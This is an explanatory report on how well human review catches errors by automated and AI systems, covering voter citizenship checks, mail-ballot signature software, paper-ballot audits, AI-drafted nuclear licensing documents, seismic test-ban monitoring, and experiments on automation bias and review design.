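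Researchers at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, obtained detailed data from four jurisdictions and found that 22 per cent of flagged people were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). They concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the sole test of citizenship but is useful as a first screen, Nissenbaum reported in December in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (2026). In Texas, the 578 confirmed mistakes were 21 per cent of the flags but only about one in 31,000 of the registrations searched. Some summaries put the finding as one in five *voters*, which is therefore wrong by a factor of thousands.

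Each side of the dispute can quote a correct figure, because a tool can be right about more than 99.99 per cent of voters and still be wrong about a fifth of those it flags. This is possible because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) reports that an audit in Utah found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones among more than two million records. A clerk with a list of flagged names needs to know what share of the flags are wrong. None of these figures measures how many noncitizens SAVE misses, since counties investigate only the people it flags.

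In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE, ruling that it violated privacy law, but on 25 September the Supreme Court allowed its use while the case continues. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reported that by then the government had used it to check more than 65 million voters in 26 states and had flagged 28,635. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, but the majority noted that officials may still investigate individuals in that period. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found no large purges five weeks before the vote.

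A county's review also cannot undo every consequence of a flag. Brian Broderick, the federal official in charge of SAVE, has said that DHS receives the flagged names for possible criminal investigation. In September a whistleblower alleged that DHS officers investigating suspected unlawful voters had to complete 40 cases a day, or about 12 minutes each, and accept the department's data as accurate, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026). If the allegations are true, those officers had neither the time nor the independent evidence to find a mistaken flag.

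### Signatures on mail ballots

Many states verify a mail ballot by comparing the signature on its envelope with signatures on file. Officials rejected about 0.8 per cent of returned mail ballots in 2020, roughly a third of them for mismatched signatures, according to the federal Election Assistance Commission's survey.

In California, a machine photographs the ballot envelope, and in counties that use verification software, the program compares the signature with images from the voter's record and produces a score. If the score is above the county's threshold, the software can accept the signature without human review. Otherwise, staff compare the signatures themselves. State law does not let the software reject a ballot. To reject one, two officials must agree, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the signature differs in several obvious ways from every signature on file.

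Even then, the county must contact the voter, who can confirm by a deadline that the signature is genuine. Officials call this *curing* the ballot. It lets the one person who knows who signed the envelope contest the decision, but it does not help a voter whose letter goes to an old address.

California thus fully automates some acceptances but involves people in every rejection. This protects voters against wrongful rejection by software but leaves some wrongful acceptances with no human check. Wrongful acceptances are also harder to reverse, because once staff separate a ballot from its envelope to keep the vote secret, they cannot find it again.

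The threshold determines how many signatures people review. In Clark County, Nevada, software accepted about 30 per cent of signatures in 2020 and staff reviewed the rest. The Trump campaign and the state Republican Party sued over the process, and a judge found no evidence that the county had counted unlawful votes or excluded lawful ones. Victor Joecks, a columnist at the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, then reported a test in which nine voters copied his handwritten versions of their names onto their envelopes. The county accepted eight. The test was too small to give an error rate, and it could not distinguish mistakes by the software from mistakes by staff.

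People without forensic training are poor at judging whether signatures are genuine. In an experiment published in 2001 by Moshe Kam and colleagues, laypeople judged 26 per cent of genuine signatures to be false, compared with 7 per cent for professional document examiners. The laypeople also accepted about 6 per cent of the false signatures, while the professionals accepted less than 1 per cent. Election staff reject so few ballots in total that they must reject genuine signatures at a much lower rate than the laypeople did. Rules such as California's, which presume that a signature is genuine, probably explain much of the difference.

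Most rejected signatures may be genuine. Suppose 10 of 100,000 envelopes carry a forged signature, and staff reject nine of those along with 0.3 per cent of the genuine ones. They would reject about 309 ballots, of which 300, or 97 per cent, came from the real voter. As with SAVE, when officials are looking for something very rare, most of the cases they flag can be false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is low.

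Rejection rates also vary among voters. Washington's State Auditor found that in the 2020 general election, counties rejected Black voters' ballots at four times the rate of white voters' ballots, and that young voters had high rejection rates too. The auditors found no evidence of bias in a sample of the counties' signature decisions. A disparity can arise without prejudiced staff, for example if some groups have fewer or older signatures on file. A 2020 Stanford Law School report found that procedures differed widely between California counties, so a voter's chance of rejection could also depend on where they lived.

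There is little public evidence about the software's own mistakes, partly because a county rarely learns who really signed an envelope. Cured ballots provide some evidence, since nearly all of them had genuine signatures that the process rejected. Automation bias is also a concern, because staff who see only the signatures that failed the software's test may expect a mismatch. A county could measure this effect by secretly mixing in some signatures that passed.

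### Auditing the count with paper ballots

Unlike a judgment about a doubtful signature, a vote count can be checked against a record of the true answer, the paper ballots. A *risk-limiting audit* uses a random sample of those ballots to check who won. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the reported winner if that winner lost. If the sample does not provide strong enough evidence, officials read more ballots, up to a full hand count, which settles the result.

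Officials start with a list of where every ballot is stored. They generate random numbers in public, often by rolling dice, and use them to choose ballots. People then retrieve those ballots and read the votes. The simplest version, a ballot-polling audit, needs only the reported result from the voting machines.

Suppose Ana beat Ben by 55 to 45 per cent in the machine count. The auditors begin with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 for each sampled ballot for Ana and by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for each one for Ben. With a risk limit of 10 per cent, they confirm the result once the score reaches 10.

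If Ana really won by the reported margin, the score tends to rise. If the two actually tied, the expected multiplier for each ballot is

0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1,

and if Ana lost, it is below 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a game that is fair or worse. Such a gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching $10, because otherwise the game would pay out more than it took in on average. The audit therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of confirming a wrong result, however the error arose and however long the auditors keep sampling.

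This audit needs about 470 ballots on average if Ana leads by ten points and about 11,600 if she leads by two, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the required sample. The total number of ballots hardly matters, so a large state needs about the same sample size as a county with the same margin.

A comparison audit is much more efficient. If the voting system keeps a record of how it read each ballot, people can compare those records with the paper ballots. Suppose the reported lead equals 2 per cent of all ballots. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so if the outcome is wrong, the machines must have misread at least 1 per cent of the ballots. In that case, the chance of finding no error in *n* randomly drawn ballots is at most 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 10 per cent at 230 ballots. In a 2012 introduction to the method, Mark Lindeman and Philip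 Stark give a rule that divides 4.8 by the margin when the sample contains no errors. For this race it requires 240 ballots, slightly more than the minimum because their method can tolerate some discrepancies.

Neither kind of audit depends on the machine's records being correct. A ballot-polling audit uses only the reported outcome, which is the claim it tests. A comparison audit uses the machine's records, but false records would disagree with the paper, and because dice determine which ballots are checked, the software cannot be programmed to falsify only the records that will go unchecked. The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack called a voting system *software-independent* if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper ballots make such a change detectable, and audits are the means of detecting it. Reviewers can also record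 what they see on a ballot before they learn what the machine recorded, so the machine's reading cannot influence theirs.

The method is less practical in very close races. Joe Biden won Georgia's 2020 presidential election by about a quarter of a percentage point, and a ballot-polling audit with a 10 per cent risk limit would have needed more than 700,000 ballots on average. For its audit, Georgia instead had people read all of its roughly five million ballots, and they confirmed the winner. In Floyd County, they also found about 2,600 ballots that staff had failed to scan, a mistake that analysis of the machine's records alone would not have revealed.

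An audit is only as reliable as the paper ballots it checks. It cannot detect ballots replaced in storage or votes cast by ineligible people, so secure storage and eligibility checks are also needed. The paper can also be wrong from the start if voters choose on a touchscreen and the machine prints the ballot. Voters must then check the printout themselves, and they often do it poorly. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran a mock election in which the machines altered one vote on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40 per cent of participants looked over the printout, and fewer than 7 per cent told a poll worker about the error. Voters who mark paper by hand do not depend on a machine to record their choice.

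## Human checks on AI in nuclear research, licensing and monitoring

Nuclear institutions increasingly use AI to search, draft and monitor, but they have been slow to let it make decisions. Engineers who assess a new reactor design have no operating history to check an analysis against, whereas election officials can check a machine count against the paper ballots.

### Why the field is cautious

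Older reactors also provide little data for testing a model, because accidents are rare. The three best-known accidents at nuclear power plants, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, involved different types of reactor and had different causes. A warning system that detects only 37 per cent of accidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of correctly recognising the data from all three, since 0.37³ is about 0.05.

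Engineers can simulate thousands more accidents, but only of the kinds they have thought of. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) describe how the 1975 study that introduced probabilistic risk assessment to US reactor regulation overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. Their report, *Fission for Algorithms*, was written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. A model trained on simulations that left out the same causes would have no examples of those accidents to learn from.

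Mistakes can also have severe consequences. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. An error in a safety analysis may go unnoticed for decades, until the conditions that expose it arise.

An applicant for a reactor licence must justify each safety claim with evidence that the regulator can trace. British rules also require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control" of a site's hazards. The claim that the fuel will stay below a certain temperature, for example, might rest on a simulation that assumes a rate of coolant flow, which is based on pump tests. A language model might produce the right temperature without providing this evidence, and an engineer would still have to establish why it was right.

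### A licence chapter drafted in a day

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool made by the company Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the equivalent of one chapter of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The department authorises its own demonstration reactors, but a commercial reactor needs a licence from the NRC, which wants the safety analysis in a different form.

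According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian searches a set of source documents for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write text with citations. Experts wrote instructions for each step that limited the model to what it could cite, specified the regulations each part had to satisfy, and included routines for it to check its own work.

Gordian produced 208 pages in about a day, which the department said would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter judged it about what one would expect of a first draft. The tool identified information missing from the source documents, but it had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating range.

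One reviewer's favourable opinion is weak evidence of quality. Neither the announcement nor Nuclear News gives an error count, the time the review took or a comparison with a human-written chapter based on the same sources. The review time matters most for the claim about speed. If each page made five technical claims and an expert needed ten minutes to trace each one to its source, checking all 208 pages would take about 173 hours, more than four working weeks for one person. A team would finish sooner, and a human draft might need much of the same checking, but the time saved would be far smaller than the contrast between a day and several weeks suggests.

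### What it takes to find a confused limit

An operating range describes how a plant normally runs, while a safety limit is a point beyond which a barrier against the release of radiation might fail. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 700 to 750 °C, and analysis shows the fuel stays intact up to 850 °C. If a draft gives 850 °C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the plant with no margin for a failed pump or a faulty thermometer. If it gives 750 °C as the safety limit, a harmless drift above that temperature would look like a breach.

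Both numbers appear in the source document, so the draft can cite a real page that contains the right figure. A reviewer who checks only that the citation exists and the numbers match will approve the error. The error resembles the rule-based mistakes that most online workers missed in the experiment with company reports, though nuclear specialists know their rules far better.

To find it, a reviewer needs the analysis that established the limit, since a summary may give the number without explaining its purpose. The reviewer must also know how the plant behaves, such as how much the temperature could rise between an alarm and a complete shutdown. A table listing every parameter with its value, its role, the supporting analysis and each place where the chapter uses it would help. The department plans a tool for documenting and resolving discrepancies, which could do part of this job.

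Spot checks would not be enough. If a chapter contains 100 parameters and three have the wrong role, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 49 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

The department intends to have AI write first drafts and experts refine and review them. An engineer who writes the chapter must decide what each number is for, whereas a reviewer reads a sentence where that decision already seems to have been made. Engineers who seldom write such chapters may also lose the knowledge they need to review them. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could deskill regulators as well as operators.

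Everstar's partners also plan to have an AI agent check drafts against NRC guidance. An agent could compare all 100 parameters without getting tired. But if it relies on a similar language model, it may confuse limits and ranges in the same places as the tool that wrote the draft. The team could test this by planting such errors and counting how many the agent and the human experts each find.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

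The NRC has not written separate rules for AI. In 2024 it reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guidance documents and concluded that they were generally sufficient, though some areas might need clarification. On its web page about AI, the NRC describes a project with French and German experts to analyse reports of events at nuclear plants while keeping expert judgment "firmly in the loop".

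The agency also uses AI in its own work. The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists reviewing applications to renew licences or raise a reactor's power, writing first drafts and preparing for inspections. Basia Sall, one of the agency's AI officials, said in June 2026 that the technology was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). According to FedScoop, NRC technology officials have compared adopting AI to needing a designated driver after a night out.

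An NRC rule completed in October 2026 makes work like Everstar's more useful. It lets commercial applicants reuse analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor* (2026). Applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement and must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Converting a document into the NRC's format is easier than identifying those differences. Someone still has to notice, for example, that a limit calculated for the demonstration reactor does not hold for a larger one.

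The NRC's commitment to expert judgment leaves open how much the experts must read. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) presented a proposal from Argonne National Laboratory for AI agents to handle routine exchanges between applicants and the NRC. In more than 1,200 documents from reviews of advanced reactors, 95 per cent of the exchanges raised no issue that blocked progress. Serious questions would go through a formal route, and Dave projected that the agents could cut review time by 65 per cent.

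Serious questions are difficult to recognise in advance. About 50 of every 1,000 exchanges would raise a blocking issue. If the software recognised 90 per cent of those, it would send the other five down the quick route, where an expert might never look at them. Before the NRC relied on such a system, a trial on past reviews could measure how many blocking issues it missed.

### Why an explanation is not enough

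The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs a project called RegLab in which regulators, plant operators and developers work through a hypothetical use of a new technology. Its first case was an AI system that monitors a plant's data in real time and flags anomalies. About 30 people attended a workshop on this case in Toronto in October 2025, according to the NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where an application has high safety implications. They wanted AI systems to give justifications that people can quantify and audit, and to keep *defence in depth*, the use of several different barriers so that one failure does not cause an accident.

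Missed anomalies are another good reason for this conclusion, besides the evidence that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs. When a monitoring system misses an anomaly, there is no output to explain. An operator who relies on its alarms would then miss the anomaly too, which is an omission error, however clearly the system explained the alarms it did raise.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes some safeguards that participants suggested. Fixed rules or a physics model could corroborate the AI's output, and strict limits could stop the system from operating under conditions its training did not cover. As with the two people who must verify a biometric match, the second check adds less if both can fail for the same reason. If the AI and a physics model each miss one anomaly in 100, and their misses are independent, one in 10,000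 will get past both. If they also share a sensor that fails in one case in 1,000 and hides the anomaly from both, about 11 in 10,000 will.

RegLab's conclusions are informed people's judgements about a hypothetical system, so they do not show how well such a system would perform. The participants called for standards for testing AI and for work on where to set its practical boundaries.

### The proposed ban and the industry's reply

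In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute asks the US government to prohibit generative AI throughout nuclear permitting. Guerra and Khlaaf make the fullest version of the argument in *Fission for Algorithms*. They hold that permitting documents are only a means of ensuring that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control those risks. An applicant who generates the documents without doing the reasoning could meet the formal requirements without gaining that understanding or control.

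Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that human review will not make up for this. A language model can write convincing text with subtle errors or omissions, and automation bias makes these hard even for experts to find. Reviewing the text thoroughly enough to find them might take longer than writing it. Guerra and Khlaaf cite NASA researchers who found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people who must supervise the result, and who warned that the change in people's role "might set the human up to fail".

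Some of the supporting evidence is weak or out of date. Guerra and Khlaaf note that GPT-4o answered fewer than half the questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge. That model dates from 2024, and the test measured what models could recall unaided, whereas Gordian works from documents. They also cite a trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, but the trial used tools from early 2025 and did not involve licensing. People also make mistakes when they write applications, and nobody can say whether AI drafts are worse without a count of those mistakes.

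The argument about understanding does not depend on the model's error rate, so more accurate models would not refute it. But it supports a narrower rule than a complete ban. A regulator could question an applicant's engineers without letting them consult the document, and refuse the licence if they could not explain why a limit was set at its value. A ban would also rule out uses that leave the reasoning to people, such as searching old licensing records.

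Developers reply that people remain in charge. Nelli Babayan of Microsoft, whose software drafts safety reports for the Idaho National Laboratory, said the output is "created for human refinement", according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear AI script*. In Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that people do the final validation and AI helps them make sure a safety analysis has no gaps.

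The assurance about final validation assumes that people will catch the errors, which the critics dispute. Streiffer's point about gaps is stronger, because an engineer loses some time when a tool wrongly reports a gap, but the analysis improves when it finds a real one. However, engineers may stop looking for gaps the tool does not report.

Time pressure makes that more likely, because tight deadlines make AI drafts attractive and leave less time to check them. A presidential order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors, and Trey Lauderdale, who heads the licensing software company Atomic Canyon, told Axios that the agency and the industry will need a lot of help to meet such deadlines.

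AI has meanwhile reached most existing plants in a more limited role. Developers have offered AI assistants to nearly all of the 94 US reactors, and most of these offers have been accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The assistants search records and help with paperwork. The two main ones give their results to people and have no role in operating the plant. Khlaaf fears that these limits will not last, and told 404 Media that slides from the Department of Energy included "the elimination of human intervention", as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

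### AROMA-GPT and a physics model

Researchers are also developing systems that would advise reactor operators directly. Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes one called AROMA-GPT, built by Zavier Ndum Ndum and Yang Liu at the university. It is built around a *digital twin*, a computer model that uses physics to calculate how a reactor's condition changes over time. A language model draws on the twin, technical documents and specialised software to explain what the reactor is doing and suggest what to do next, and a person then decides whether to act.

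In a related project, described in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), the operator types a question, such as whether it is safe to increase the reactor's power, and the software sends it to a language model along with current readings from the facility. With only the written reply, the operator would have to judge whether it sounded plausible. If the operator could also see the temperature that a physics model predicts at the higher power, and the limit it must stay below, they could check the advice against figures the language model did not produce.

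The digital twin also lets the researchers test situations that would be difficult or dangerous to create in a real plant. This is useful for studying advanced reactors, many of which do not exist yet, but the results are weaker evidence because an unbuilt reactor has no operating data to correct the twin. If the twin's equations leave something out, the AI's advice and the operator's check could both be wrong.

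Ndum says that keeping people involved in decisions makes the system safe. Texas A&M University's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) quotes Liu as saying "you just need to verify" about another of the group's tools, which searches NRC documents. The experiments on automation bias suggest that verifying is the difficult part. The researchers could measure that difficulty by having trained operators use AROMA-GPT on the twin while the tool sometimes gives wrong advice.

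*GURU* (2026) proposes a human-on-the-loop arrangement for small reactors in places with no crew and an unreliable communications link. A person cannot approve each action there, so the controller runs the plant while a distant supervisor watches and can shut it down. The learned model may propose an action, but validated physics determines whether it is allowed. If the reactor leaves its safe range, a conventional protection system takes over and alerts the supervisor. This arrangement relies less on the supervisor's vigilance and more on engineers having defined the safe range correctly.

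### Monitoring nuclear tests

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation set up to verify compliance, already runs a worldwide network of sensors that pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and infrasound (very low-frequency sound) in the air. Software groups signals from different stations into events and locates each one. Nearly all of these events are natural, mostly earthquakes.

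Analysts receive an automatic list of events about six hours after the data come in. They reject false events, correct the details of real ones and search the recordings for any that the software missed. Events that meet certain criteria go into a reviewed list, and those that meet stricter criteria go into the final bulletin. The CTBTO supplies the analysis but leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

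Several studies have counted the analysts' changes. Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues, in *The Iterative Processing Framework*, present figures from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, examined 13 years of CTBTO records. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre Seismic*, looked at events that analysts found by scanning the recordings.

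| Source | What analysts did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Tibi and colleagues | Rejected automatic events as false | About 43% of the automatic list |
| Tibi and colleagues | Added missed events | About 10% of the reviewed list in 2001, 30% in 2017 |
| Wang and colleagues | Added missed events, 2010–2022 | 27% of the reviewed list, or 36% by another way of matching events |
| Ali and Alamneh | Added missed events by scanning | About 17% of the final bulletin |

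The lower figure for the final bulletin is to be expected, because most events that analysts add are small, and small events often fail the bulletin's stricter criteria. Wang and colleagues counted 167,966 additions, about 36 a day. Half of them had signals from fewer than four stations. For every 100 automatic events, analysts reject roughly 43, keep 57 and add 21.

The analysts clearly do more than approve the software's output. They have the original recordings, so they can check an event against evidence instead of judging whether the software's answer looks reasonable. They also search for events the software missed, whereas a clerk with a list of flagged voters does not search for omissions. The automatic list contains so many errors that review easily passes the break-even test and analysts have little chance to become complacent.

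Human analysts can also use evidence the software neglects. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification* explains that standard systems rely almost entirely on the stations that detected a signal. If a nearby station should have recorded an event and did not, the missing detection is a reason to doubt that the event happened.

The software missed a magnitude 4.4 event near the coast of Chile. The event reached eight seismic stations, but the software correctly identified the type of wave at only one of them. The event appeared on an early automatic list but was missing from the later ones until an analyst restored it. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, was smaller, at magnitude 4.1, but the automatic system detected it and the five tests that followed. The missed event therefore does not show that the system would overlook a test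 there, and coverage near the Chilean event was also poor.

The analysts' list is not complete either. An expert's far more detailed catalogue for two weeks in May 2010 contained 11,378 events, and the reviewed list lacked 9,802 of them. Tibi and colleagues used this catalogue to test software that imitates some of the analysts' work, such as searching for signals that should have arrived at other stations. The software found about 6 per cent more genuine events than the reviewed list contained. The comparison is unfair to the software in one respect, because the catalogue included everything on the reviewed list, so none of the analysts' events could be counted as false. But the software did produce false events, which someone would have to remove.

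The CTBTO has since given analysts a machine-learning tool, NET-VISA, that suggests events missing from the automatic list. It learns from lists that analysts have corrected. The tool would lose this source of examples if the CTBTO stopped reviewing events, and it might learn to miss any kind of event that analysts consistently overlooked.

### The false alarm of 1983

Analysts of seismic data have hours to reach a view, but Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, had minutes. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

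Petrov gave several reasons for the decision. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the warning system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain.

The rarity of nuclear attacks supports his judgement, just as the rarity of noncitizen voters helps explain why so many of SAVE's flags are wrong. If, for example, the chance of an attack on a given night were one in 100,000 and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000, false alarms would outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1. The unusual number of missiles was a further reason to doubt the alarm.

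Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a confident but wrong output under extreme pressure, using knowledge the machine lacked. But he may not have prevented a nuclear war. His superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the launches, and Russian officials have since said that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several sources. Petrov believed that other officers on the same shift would have passed the alarm on as real, which suggests that the safeguard depended on who was on duty.

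One success also does not establish how often human checks catch errors. People remember Petrov because he was right, but human judgment failed in another famous case. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

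Judging officers like Petrov as reviewers requires knowing how they responded to all the false alarms and how often they would dismiss a real one. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision as Petrov that night. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so nobody has been able to measure how often officers would dismiss a real alarm.

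## Which designs make human review work better

Supporters of human review can accept that reviewers miss many mistakes and still blame how institutions set up the task. Their case for fixing review depends on whether a new design helps reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones or only makes them more willing to reject both.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. If the reviewer has to commit to a judgement before seeing the answer, it becomes a second opinion, and a disagreement is a reason to look again. Researchers call this kind of design a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people think about a case before they can accept a suggestion.

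*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that cognitive forcing functions reduced over-reliance on AI more than simply showing people explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought the most, so they may do least for the reviewers most tempted to approve the AI's output without checking it.

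Later results are less encouraging. Judging first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, where physicians gave up correct answers once the AI disagreed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar problem among pathologists, whose final estimates depended almost as much on the AI's figure as on their own initial one. In about 7 per cent of cases, they abandoned a correct initial assessment after wrong advice from the AI. Reviewers who judge first form their initial answer without the AI's influence, but they can still abandon it afterwards.

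*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared showing people the AI's suggestions first with showing them later. In the study, 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Once everyone had seen both the images and the AI's suggestions, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions first did worse. Among physicians who read explanations written by a language model, the share who were right only where the AI was right also rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the AI's suggestions first.

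An institution can go further and prevent the reviewer from revising the judgement at all. In the *hybrid confirmation tree* proposed by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a* and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

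*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

If people are right 80 per cent of the time and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the tree is right 92.8 per cent of the time. If the AI is 99 per cent accurate, the tree is right only 95.7 per cent of the time, so the AI would do better alone. With people this accurate, the tree beats the AI only when the AI is less than about 94 per cent accurate.

The team applied the tree to more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. These results were calculated from past answers, and reviewers might behave differently if they knew a colleague could outvote them.

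The tree also has a serious drawback for institutions that rely on people to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time and the tree made better use of the AI's correct answers. People with advice tended to keep their own answers. They adopted a correct AI answer that contradicted their own only 34 per cent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80 per cent of the time, whereas the second person in the tree rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time in the same situation.

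### Warnings on particular cases

A warning can direct a reviewer to the outputs that most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, and posted the results in June. Participants needed at least 10 hours of training in language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

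Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for the recommendation in each case. The rating was the average of assessments by three other language models.

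Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be small. One group got both cues and the other got neither, so the trial cannot show whether the traffic light would have worked without the benchmark figure.

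This help came from three other AI models that had already looked for errors, so the trial does not show that the physicians became better at finding them by themselves. An advocate of full automation could fairly ask whether the models would have done as well without the physicians, which the trial did not test. Models may also miss the same errors, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make a physician less careful than no light at all.

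The trial's high error rate also made the warnings unusually informative. Suppose a red light appears on 90 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of correct ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about 95 per cent of red lights mark a real mistake. If one in 100 is wrong, only about 15 per cent of red lights do, and physicians might start to ignore them. But the warnings would still save work, because a physician who checked only the red cases would open about six files in 100 and see 90 per cent of the mistakes.

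A system can also show how uncertain it is. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when a prediction came with this information than when it came alone. It also cites research in which a permanent disclaimer tended to help people rely on a language model appropriately, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down.

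### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer find mistakes, because the reviewer can check its reasons against the case. A radiologist who reads that a lump has an irregular border can look at the border. This works only if the reviewer checks the reasons and can recognise a bad one.

The laypeople in the *Nature Medicine* study had to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. Its suggestion came in one of four forms, and the table shows how each form changed people's accuracy compared with their unaided answers.

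| What accompanied the AI's prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map of the important areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| An explanation by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation gives non-experts an illusion of understanding, and that mentioning an irregular border can lead them to see one.

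The physicians had a harder task, naming the condition from a much wider range of possibilities. Wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But the physicians were right only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Stronger evidence for the role of expertise is that medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. Adding written explanations to the prediction did not significantly change the physicians' accuracy, but their confidence better matched whether they were right.

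Expertise offered less protection in an experiment led by Harvard Business School researchers. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 228 people who screened 48 proposals with no AI, with AI recommendations, or with recommendations and written reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners, and the proposals came from a global health competition. Adding written reasons to the recommendations made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions.

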